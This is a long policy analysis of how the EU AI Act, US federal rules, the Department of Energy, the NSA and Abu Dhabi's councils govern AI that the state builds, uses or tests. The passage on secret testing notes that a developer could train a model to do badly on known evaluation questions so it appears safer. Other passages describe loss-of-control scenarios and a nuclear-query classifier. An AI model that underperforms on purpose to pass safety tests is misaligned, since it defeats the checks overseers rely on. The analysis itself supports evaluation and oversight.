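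The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the high-risk uses, including decisions on who gets or loses public benefits and many tasks in policing, migration and border control. Tax is not listed separately, and the Act's introductory text states that systems for administrative tax and customs proceedings are not law enforcement systems. Software that picks tax returns for audit will therefore usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

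The provider of a listed system can argue that the system does only a minor task and poses no significant risk. That argument fails if the system profiles people, according to the copy of Article 6 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission was supposed to explain by February 2026 how to classify systems, but in May it was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

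### Deadlines for systems already in use

The European Union's July 2026 amendments moved the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already in service by then, the Act is stricter on the public sector. Under *Article 111*, a system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, while a company's existing system has to comply only if its design changes significantly.

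The amendments gave ministries more time by moving the cut-off for "existing" systems to December 2027 while keeping the August 2030 deadline. Under the original wording, a benefits system launched in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. The ministry would now have more than two and a half years to make it comply, which is a reason to launch before the cut-off. The grace period also covers later copies of the same design, so if a supplier lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off, a ministry could buy an identical one in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

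The EU's own border and police databases get the longest extension. They include Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. AI components that enter service in these databases before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Many people in the databases are foreigners who can't vote in the EU, so they have little political influence over how carefully officials test the software.

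None of these extensions applies to the Act's bans, which cover old and new systems alike.

### Fines for public bodies

A company that uses a banned form of AI can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and most other breaches carry a maximum of €15 million or 3%, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far such fines apply to its public bodies, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* shows, so a country could decide not to fine its ministries. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 99(8).

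EU data protection law also lets governments decide whether public authorities can be fined, and they have chosen differently. Germany generally exempts its public authorities from data protection fines. The Dutch regulator fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million for a banned practice, according to CMS, another law firm. That is about 4% of the fixed amount a company risks.

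The Act lets national authorities stop a ministry from using a faulty system, so low fines matter less. But an order to switch off a benefits system could interrupt payments to people who need them, so authorities might hesitate to use their strongest power on the most important systems.

### Police exceptions and the closed register

The original bans have applied since February 2025, and several still allow some police uses. The ban on using faces or other biometric data to sort people by race, religion or political opinions does not cover categorising such data for law enforcement, according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company. The ban on predicting crime applies only to predictions based solely on a person's profile or personality. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that police may still use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective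 facts linked to a crime.

The best-known exceptions concern live facial recognition in public places. The ban itself is aimed at law enforcement, so here the Act starts out stricter on the police than on a shopping centre, which must instead follow data protection law. Police can still use the technology for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
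- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- locating a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* lists the second and third purposes. A country must first pass a law allowing such searches, and a court or independent authority must approve each one. In urgent cases, police can begin a search and seek approval within 24 hours. Searches of recorded footage come under the high-risk rules, not the ban.

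Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The second allows for defences in national law, which can protect authorities that generate such material to investigate crimes.

Secrecy gives the police a broader advantage by making their ordinary use of AI hard to check. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the closed section of the EU database, which covers policing, migration and border control, also contains less detail about each system than the public section. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reproduces the full list of required details and marks what these agencies can leave out. The agencies do not have to describe a system's data and logic, or summarise their assessment of its effects on people's rights. Even a supervisor with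 access to the closed section would therefore need to ask for more information before judging whether a system was safe.

Police have good reason to hide the details of a system if criminals could use them to evade it. They have less reason to hide that they use that type of system, which a public entry could disclose without describing how the system works.

### Duties that fall mainly on public bodies

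Before a public body uses most kinds of high-risk AI, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out this duty, which starts in December 2027. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, who could be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must explain how staff will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

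Private companies that provide public services have the same duty, as do organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A ministry that uses high-risk AI to screen job applicants also has this duty, but a private employer that uses the same software does not.

The body that wants to use the system carries out the assessment itself. It must send the results to the supervisor but does not need approval to go ahead. The AI Office must provide a template questionnaire, and the July 2026 amendments let the body refer to its data protection assessment or include parts of it. An official who has already promised the minister a new system could fill in the questionnaire without looking hard for problems. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and leaves national authorities free to examine systems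 more rigorously.

Registration is the other extra duty. Suppliers must register most Annex III systems, but only public bodies must also register their use of them. Outside policing and migration, anyone will be able to look up which systems a ministry uses and read a summary of the rights assessment for each. A ministry may not use a system that its supplier has failed to register.

These registration rules have formally applied since August 2026, because legislators did not postpone that part of the Act. But the rule that determines which systems are high-risk starts only in December 2027, so registration probably has little practical effect until then. Providers must still register systems they consider too minor to be high-risk, but legislators removed the requirement to summarise their reasons in the database. Supervisors can ask for those reasons, but journalists and claimants cannot.

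### The same fraud model in a bank and a welfare ministry

Suppose a company sells a model that scores how likely people are to be committing fraud. A bank runs it on its customers, and a welfare ministry runs it on people who claim housing benefit. The bank's duties depend on whether it also uses the score to decide who gets a loan.

| | Bank, fraud detection only | Bank, also deciding on loans | Welfare ministry |
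|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must assess effects on rights? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must register its use? | No | No | Yes, publicly |
| Must tell people about the AI and explain decisions? | Not under the high-risk rules | Yes | Yes |
| Start date for a new system | None | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for an older, unchanged system | None | None | 2 August 2030 |
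| Highest fine for misusing a high-risk system | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Set by national law; possibly zero |

The bank is exempt in the first column because Annex III's creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The entry on public benefits has no such exception. The ministry might argue that its score only selects files for a caseworker and does not determine who is eligible. This argument would probably fail, because Recital 58 of the EU AI Act also addresses systems that check whether people are legitimately entitled to their benefits.

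The ministry has the most duties but may face the smallest penalty. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion that misused the model for lending could be fined up to €300 million. Neither figure in the table applies to skipping the rights assessment, because Article 27 is not among the provisions that carry the €15 million ceiling. Each country sets its own penalty for skipping it, for both banks and ministries.

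Both organisations can check whether the model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others. Since 27 July 2026, the Act has allowed users of AI to process sensitive personal data for this purpose when other data is not enough. The Act does not require them to check, although the supplier of a high-risk model must look for bias.

### The American rules for federal agencies

The United States has no general federal law requiring private companies to assess their AI systems or publish a list of them, but the White House budget office (OMB) requires federal agencies to do both. Its current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), an April 2025 memorandum that does not cover national security systems.

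The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which the National Law Review describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement minimum practices for these uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists practices including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, safeguards against failure and a way for people to appeal.

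FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported meeting the requirements for 90 high-impact uses, including AI that helps review colonoscopies. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updated inventories, so the public knew least about some of the most intrusive uses, such as Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them.

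An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver publicly. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB also asks for information on waivers alongside the annual inventory, but it does not appear to have published a total. FedScoop identified one waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and described the Energy Department as one of the few agencies using any. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so the waived review was not required.

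The low number of waivers is not strong evidence that agencies follow the rules, because an agency needs no waiver for a use it decides is not high-impact. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft office assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well have been correct, since office software rarely determines anyone's rights. But the agencies were judging their own systems, and FedScoop had already found that agencies differed in how thoroughly they identified high-impact uses.

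The public inventories are the memorandum's best feature because they let outsiders notice such changes, but they are easy to lose. M-25-21 kept many practices from the Biden administration memorandum it replaced, and a later administration could drop them without asking Congress.

### Whether people who cannot opt out are owed more

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that people often cannot opt out of state services the way they can leave a private company. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argued there that people should expect more transparency from the state than from companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign AI Demands More Than Just Data Centers and Chips* (2026) reports both remarks. Recital 58 of the AI Act similarly describes people who claim benefits as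 typically dependent on them and vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

One objection is that people cannot easily opt out of some private services either. Few can manage without a bank account, and a loan applicant has no real alternative if every lender uses the same software and rejects them. This suggests that the standard should depend on how much people need a service and whether they can get it elsewhere, not simply on who provides it. The AI Act partly follows this approach by requiring lenders and some insurers to assess how their AI affects people's rights.

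Another objection is that the state already answers to voters and courts, and must usually give reasons for its decisions. Someone refused a benefit can appeal, while a bank can often turn a customer away with little explanation. But these protections work only if people know that software influenced the decision. In the Dutch SyRI case, the court objected partly because the system was too opaque for people to check or challenge its results.

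Stricter rules also have a downside for the people they protect. If an assessment delays a tool that would process disability claims faster, claimants wait longer for money. The risk of delay is a good reason to keep the paperwork short, but a weaker reason to drop testing, because a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may wait even longer to get it back.

The argument about opting out is strongest for policing and borders, because people cannot choose whether to be suspects and asylum seekers cannot choose a different border agency, whereas someone can decide not to claim a benefit, though with some hardship. Yet these are the areas where the EU keeps its register closed and where American agencies were slowest to publish. If dependence on the state justifies a higher standard, a secret police system should at least have an outside supervisor who can see the whole file.

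## US agencies that build or use AI models and test them in secret

The US Department of Energy builds AI models for science and weapons research and tests private companies' models for nuclear risk. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects sensitive American ones, decides which private models are so good at hacking that the government should see them before release. Both agencies keep most of their testing secret, so outsiders have to judge it from the agencies' legal powers, organisation and the little they publish.

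### The Department of Energy as a developer

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy leads the mission through its 17 national laboratories, which house some of the world's fastest supercomputers. After a year, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and its partners had contributed $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project will simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in a day. Another will use AI in designing, licensing and running nuclear plants.

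The department also wants more general models that scientists can adapt to their own fields. In August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce open models. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is meant to modernise old scientific code, run simulations and analyse experiments. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the private company trains, evaluates and releases the model, while government scientists supply data, help design the evaluations and check the results. The department presents the model as its own, so it is a developer even though Arcee does the training.

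The department's weapons work, run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is more secretive. A week after the Genesis order, NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for ideas on developing AI on classified systems. It wants to develop nuclear weapons faster and to work with outside partners on "self-improving AI models" for advanced physics and engineering. That term could mean a model that learns from each new experiment or one that rewrites its own code, and the second would be much harder to control.

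According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the team adapts leading American companies' models for the department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The department can therefore have a frontier model without training one, and the government's most capable models may be modified versions of private ones.

### Nuclear-risk testing

The NNSA leads the government's tests of whether frontier models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, according to the Department of Energy. The agency has an advantage over private companies because most of their staff lack the security clearances needed to know which answers would be dangerous. Anthropic says it works with the NNSA because nuclear information is sensitive. The agency has assessed Anthropic's models since April 2024.

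The NNSA and Anthropic later built a classifier, a program that separates harmless questions about nuclear technology from possible attempts to learn about weapons. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used artificial prompts to train and test the program. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful queries and flagged no harmless ones.

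About three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful, because missing 5.2% of them reduced overall accuracy by only about four percentage points. In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than it did in the test. A perfect score on a small number of harmless prompts does not prove that this rate is low. If the test had 300 prompts, about 70 would have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless conversations would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on them.

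Anthropic has since run the classifier on real conversations and reports that it seems to work well, but Anthropic is one of the two organisations that built it. The NNSA has also now helped build a safeguard for a product it tests. If it later assessed Anthropic's models with the classifier switched on, it would partly be evaluating its own work.

### Rivals, suppliers and the department's own models

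The private models that the department tests may compete with its own model, Genesis-Science-1. If the results led a company to block more physics questions, some scientists might switch to Genesis-Science-1. For now, the department has little reason to want this, because its own staff build on the same companies' models. It would have more reason if it trained a frontier model from scratch and had to justify the cost.

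The department also depends on companies whose models it assesses. NNSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's models were running on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It said the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. Los Alamos had also worked with OpenAI to assess the models' reasoning abilities.

A bad test result would not necessarily stop the laboratories from using a model, because one that can provide too much information about nuclear weapons for public release might be what a weapons laboratory wants. The laboratories have more to lose from a damaged relationship with a supplier. Axios reported in 2025 that major AI companies were starting to sell to the government at deep discounts, and a company that resented a harsh assessment could raise its prices or offer less help. The $2.5 billion in contributions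 to Genesis creates a similar problem whenever a contributor also submits a model for testing.

The conflict is most direct when the department judges its own models. The Genesis models team builds models and also creates the benchmarks, or standard tests, for their reliability and safety. Arcee and the department's own scientists evaluate Genesis-Science-1. Neither Arcee nor the department appears to have named an independent body to test the model for safety, and no outside safety test of any Genesis model appears to have been published.

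The Department of Energy has invited universities, companies and nonprofits to supply data and tests for its open models, and it will give those it selects early access. These participants may find faults that the developers missed, but they will not be independent evaluators, because the department chooses them and they will work with the developers.

The department reviews laboratory material before Arcee can train on it, which should keep classified information out of the model. This review does not rule out other dangers, such as a model that combines harmless facts in a harmful way. The department cannot recall the model's weights (its parameters) after publishing them, so a safety test would have to come before release to prevent misuse.

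### Whether the builders and testers have different superiors

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) are separate up to a point. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, leads the Genesis Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), and Brandon Williams heads the NNSA. By law, the only department officials who can give NNSA staff orders are their own administrator and the energy secretary, so Gil could not order them to approve a Genesis model.

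Both under secretaries, however, report to the energy secretary, who would have to answer for a Genesis model that failed. The department therefore does badly on the question of who answers for the state's model. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit and AI Security Institute similarly share a department.

The NNSA also builds AI. Two of its weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 13 Genesis projects (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). Much of that work concerns fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, and a specialised fusion model would pose little of the risk that the NNSA tests for. But if the agency tested a frontier model that the Genesis team had adapted for weapons research, its staff would be judging a tool that they or their colleagues wanted to use.

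### S. 2938 and compulsory testing

The nuclear tests are voluntary for companies. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, which would create a much broader, compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would cover AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The department could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

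Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. No one could release a covered system without meeting these duties. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. OpenAI could probably afford this for a while, but it would ruin many smaller developers.

The bill requires developers to take part in the testing programme, but a company could still release a system that did badly on every test. The department would evaluate systems without the power to forbid their release on safety grounds. Within 360 days, it would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

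The department would have a lot of discretion over what counted as a bad result. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes use by foreign enemies, threats to critical infrastructure, damage to civil liberties and "loss-of-control" scenarios. These scenarios include an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could cover a chatbot that answered in English after a user asked for French. Almost any model would sometimes do this, so the department would have to decide which failures in its classified tests were serious.

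If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

The department would have a conflict of interest that could make it too harsh on private companies. Its reports of danger would strengthen the case for a government takeover, and its laboratories and supercomputers would make it well suited to house the companies' models. A department that wanted a bigger role in AI could therefore benefit from alarming results. However, it could only propose nationalisation, and Congress would have to pass a law to carry it out. Legislators may also prefer to have a plan ready than to improvise one in an emergency.

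The department would also receive its potential competitors' most valuable secrets. No clause in the bill limits the department to using their code and weights for testing, or keeps that material from the Genesis team. General trade secret laws would give companies some protection, but an engineer who had studied a rival's training methods could not easily forget them.

### Whether S. 2938 would cover the department's own models

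The bill applies to a "person" that designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but it does not define "person". In everyday speech the word does not include a government department, and American courts usually read it the same way.

The leading recent case is *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The Postal Service had asked the patent office to cancel a company's patent on handling undeliverable mail, under a law that lets a "person" make such requests. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that a federal agency is not a "person" under that law, relying on a long-standing presumption that the word excludes the government unless a law's text or context shows otherwise.

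In that case the presumption denied an agency a benefit, while under S. 2938 it would free the department from a duty. The context of the bill also suggests that the department is exempt. Developers must give the energy secretary materials on request, and it would be odd for the secretary to request them from himself. Fining the department would move money from one federal account to another. A court would therefore probably hold that the department was not covered.

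Congress can easily avoid this problem by adding a definition to S. 2938 that includes federal agencies. The Clean Air Act, one of the two laws in Konisky and Teodoro's study of public and private polluters, defines "person" this way. The change would bring the department's models into the programme, although the department would then be testing itself.

The bill would apply more easily to private contractors than to the department. Companies and universities manage nearly all the national laboratories for the government, and the companies that operate them are "persons", as is Arcee. A contractor might argue that it was only following the government's instructions, but it could not rely on the bill's wording as the department could.

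The commerce condition would exclude some systems regardless of who built them. The bill borrows its definition of commerce from federal gun law, where it means, roughly, trade that crosses state lines. A model that anyone in the country can download would probably meet this condition even if it were free, but a classified model that never left a weapons laboratory probably would not. Using such a classified model internally would also not break the ban on deployment, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

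Genesis-Science-1's size might matter more than any of these definitions. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but activates only some of them for each token. If Genesis-Science-1 were similar and activated a tenth of its parameters, it would need about 420 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers normally report using far less, so the model would probably fall below the threshold.

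The frontier models that the department adapts are more likely to exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory contractor that substantially modified a model already above that threshold would count as a developer under the bill, as long as the model was for use in commerce. The bill would therefore be more likely to cover the department's adapted models than the one it calls its own, but it would still not cover the classified ones.

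Congress does not appear to have acted on S. 2938. Like Sanders's bill, it will have to be reintroduced in January 2027, and its supporters could then add a definition of "person".

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

While Congress considered compulsory tests, the president set up a voluntary system by executive order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directed several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. A model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

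Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the models with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They also work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

| | S. 2938 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill, not passed | In force since June 2026 |
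| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, set in law | Classified measure of cyber ability |
| Who can change the threshold? | Congress | Executive agencies |
| Dangers covered | Many, including loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, or pay at least $1 million a day | Officially no |
| Who receives results? | Developers and Congress | Developers, when agencies think it appropriate |
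| Agencies' own models | Probably not covered | Not mentioned |

A secret threshold has some practical advantages. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that developers can stay just below a published limit on computing, or improve a model afterwards with methods that need little computing. Measuring ability directly avoids these problems. But only the government knows whether a model has passed the secret test, whereas a company can calculate whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations.

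The NSA has reason to want models that are good at hacking, because it needs to find weaknesses in foreign computer systems. The models that most worry defenders may be the most useful for this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, also tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA is one of those agencies, so it helps decide how to treat tools that its own employees are supposed to use.

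It is hard to predict how this would affect the agency's decisions. The agency might set a low threshold to see more models early, or it might be lenient with a company whose help it needed. It might also want to delay a model's public release so that foreign targets had less time to use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. The order requires suitable limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public cannot see those limits.

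The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. This objection would hold even if the NSA had no use for the models, because an honest agency can still write a bad test and will have trouble noticing its flaws if it also interprets the results. The article proposes outside assessors and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

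The Congressional Research Service also notes that a major developer might refuse to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find serious risks, and that a federal store of sensitive information about leading models could attract hackers. The order does not address models that agencies build themselves, so if the NSA developed its own hacking model, the order would not require another agency to examine it.

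### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

The White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews around 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. Its complaint calls the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

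The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's reply of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

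- the framework itself, which is seven pages long;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which discusses legal authority;
- 28 messages, totalling 46 pages, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on legal protections for confidential business information, advice to the president and information about cyber threats. These reasons are stronger for some pages than for others. Publishing the names of trusted partners could show hackers which companies have unreleased models and expose the AI companies' customer lists. Foreign enemies seem less likely to benefit from knowing how long a review takes or whether a developer can appeal.

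The messages also show that the government has shared some of this information with private companies, so the businesses under review know more about the rules than Congress and the public do. This does not prove that the secrecy is unnecessary, because those companies may have staff with security clearances. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists things outsiders still do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on companies for early access to their models. If the framework restricted that access, an American agency could limit an independent check on the same models without announcing it.

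### The June action against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department cast doubt on the word "voluntary" by applying export controls to Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. In practice, the whole public lost access until 1 July.

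Export controls are a poor fit for this purpose. Under the usual theory, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. But according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count as a release. The Biden administration had planned a rule creating a specific category for model weights, but the Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025.

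OpenAI was more cautious. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. It released the model broadly after the administration gave its approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. It accepts that the action may have been legitimate, since Mythos had serious hacking abilities, but objects that the government made the decision in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

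Just Security gives a legal explanation for the word "voluntary". The administration could not have created a compulsory licence without an existing law or a new one from Congress. An informal system avoids that requirement but leaves companies without the usual protections of a licence, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

At the time, the government was also fighting Anthropic in court after their dispute over military uses, and it was discussing a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the public. Restricting Anthropic's models could have helped OpenAI, in which the government hoped to own a stake.

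There is no public evidence that this influenced the decision. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But if the government had published clear rules, it could have pointed to the test that each model failed and shown that it had treated both companies alike. Without such rules, neither the government nor Anthropic can prove whether the decision was biased.

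### The civilian testing centre

The Commerce Department also has a civilian evaluator, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which does not build models or collect intelligence. CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service reports that those agreements did not cover every leading company or require the institute to publish its findings.

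CAISSI has few of the conflicts that affect the Department of Energy and the NSA, but it is small and unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, the centre hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

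Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the AI industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would not help the public much if the centre's findings stayed secret.

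Some public work continues. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI. Other researchers can check the method of a published benchmark, but the public may not learn how a particular government model performed on it.

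CAISI has a milder conflict of interest because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and imposed the export controls on Anthropic. CAISI could face pressure to help American companies sell their models, or to find evidence for a restriction the department had already chosen. But it has no model of its own to defend, so it would be better placed than the Department of Energy to test Genesis-Science-1.

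### The case for secret testing

Some tests would be dangerous to publish. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon requires questions about the hardest steps and a reliable way to mark the answers. Together, these could guide someone trying to build one. The government publishes the results of its car crash tests, which the Associated Press contrasts with AI testing, but those results do not teach anyone how to make a car more dangerous.

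Publishing a test can also ruin it. AI developers train their models on text from the web, so a model may learn the answers to a published test without gaining the ability the test was supposed to measure. A company that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, to make it appear safer than it was. In tests of hacking ability, a model may discover real flaws in widely used software, and the tester needs time to warn the software's makers before criminals find out. Companies are also more willing to share an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets.

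These are good reasons to hide questions, answers and technical findings, but weaker reasons to hide the rules. A government could publish who runs the tests, how long they take, what happens when a model does badly and how many models have done so. CAISI's earlier reports show that an American agency can also publish some results.

Secrecy also affects private and government models differently. A company usually knows that the government has tested its model and can complain to a court or the press about unfair treatment. When an agency tests its own model, the developer and the evaluator may both want to keep a bad result quiet. No one could use classified test results to repeat Konisky and Teodoro's comparison of public and private bodies, so lenient treatment of government models could go unnoticed by outsiders for years.

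S. 2938 would require the Department of Energy to arrange independent assessments and keep them classified, which would allow outside checks without publication. But the requirement would apply only "to the extent feasible", and the department would decide what was feasible.

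## The United Arab Emirates as developer, investor and regulator

Power over AI is more concentrated in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) than in the United States. A few officials run the state's AI investments and also sit on the council that makes AI policy in Abu Dhabi.

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. The ruler of Abu Dhabi is the country's president, and the ruler of Dubai is its prime minister. Most of the state's AI projects belong to Abu Dhabi rather than the federal government, which affects who can regulate them.

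### The bodies and the people who run them

Abu Dhabi has two public developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council. The institute released three more models in October 2026, including one for the Emirati dialect of Arabic, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* that the university's K2 Horizon series has six versions, one of which can run on a watch.

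G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and AI products. MGX invests in other companies' AI. Its founding partners were G42 and Mubadala, an investment company that belongs to the Abu Dhabi government.

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council oversees AI policy in Abu Dhabi. The emirate's ruler created it on 22 January 2024, and on 11 March it announced MGX's creation, according to the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* describes the council as both driving AI regulation and leading funding, investment and research.

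The same announcement lists the council's current members, whom the ruler appointed in October 2025. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026) names six people at the fund's February meeting, and four of them sit on the council.

| Person | Role on the AI council | Role at MGX | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chair | Chair | National security adviser; chair of G42 |
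| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary general | Vice-chair | Head of Mubadala; G42 board member |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Member | Board member | Chair of Abu Dhabi's finance department |
| Peng Xiao | Member | Board member | Chief executive of G42 |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed | Vice-chair | None listed | Crown Prince; heads the emirate's government |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Member | None listed | Secretary general of the research council above Falcon's developer |
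| Omar Al Olama | None listed | None listed | Federal AI minister |

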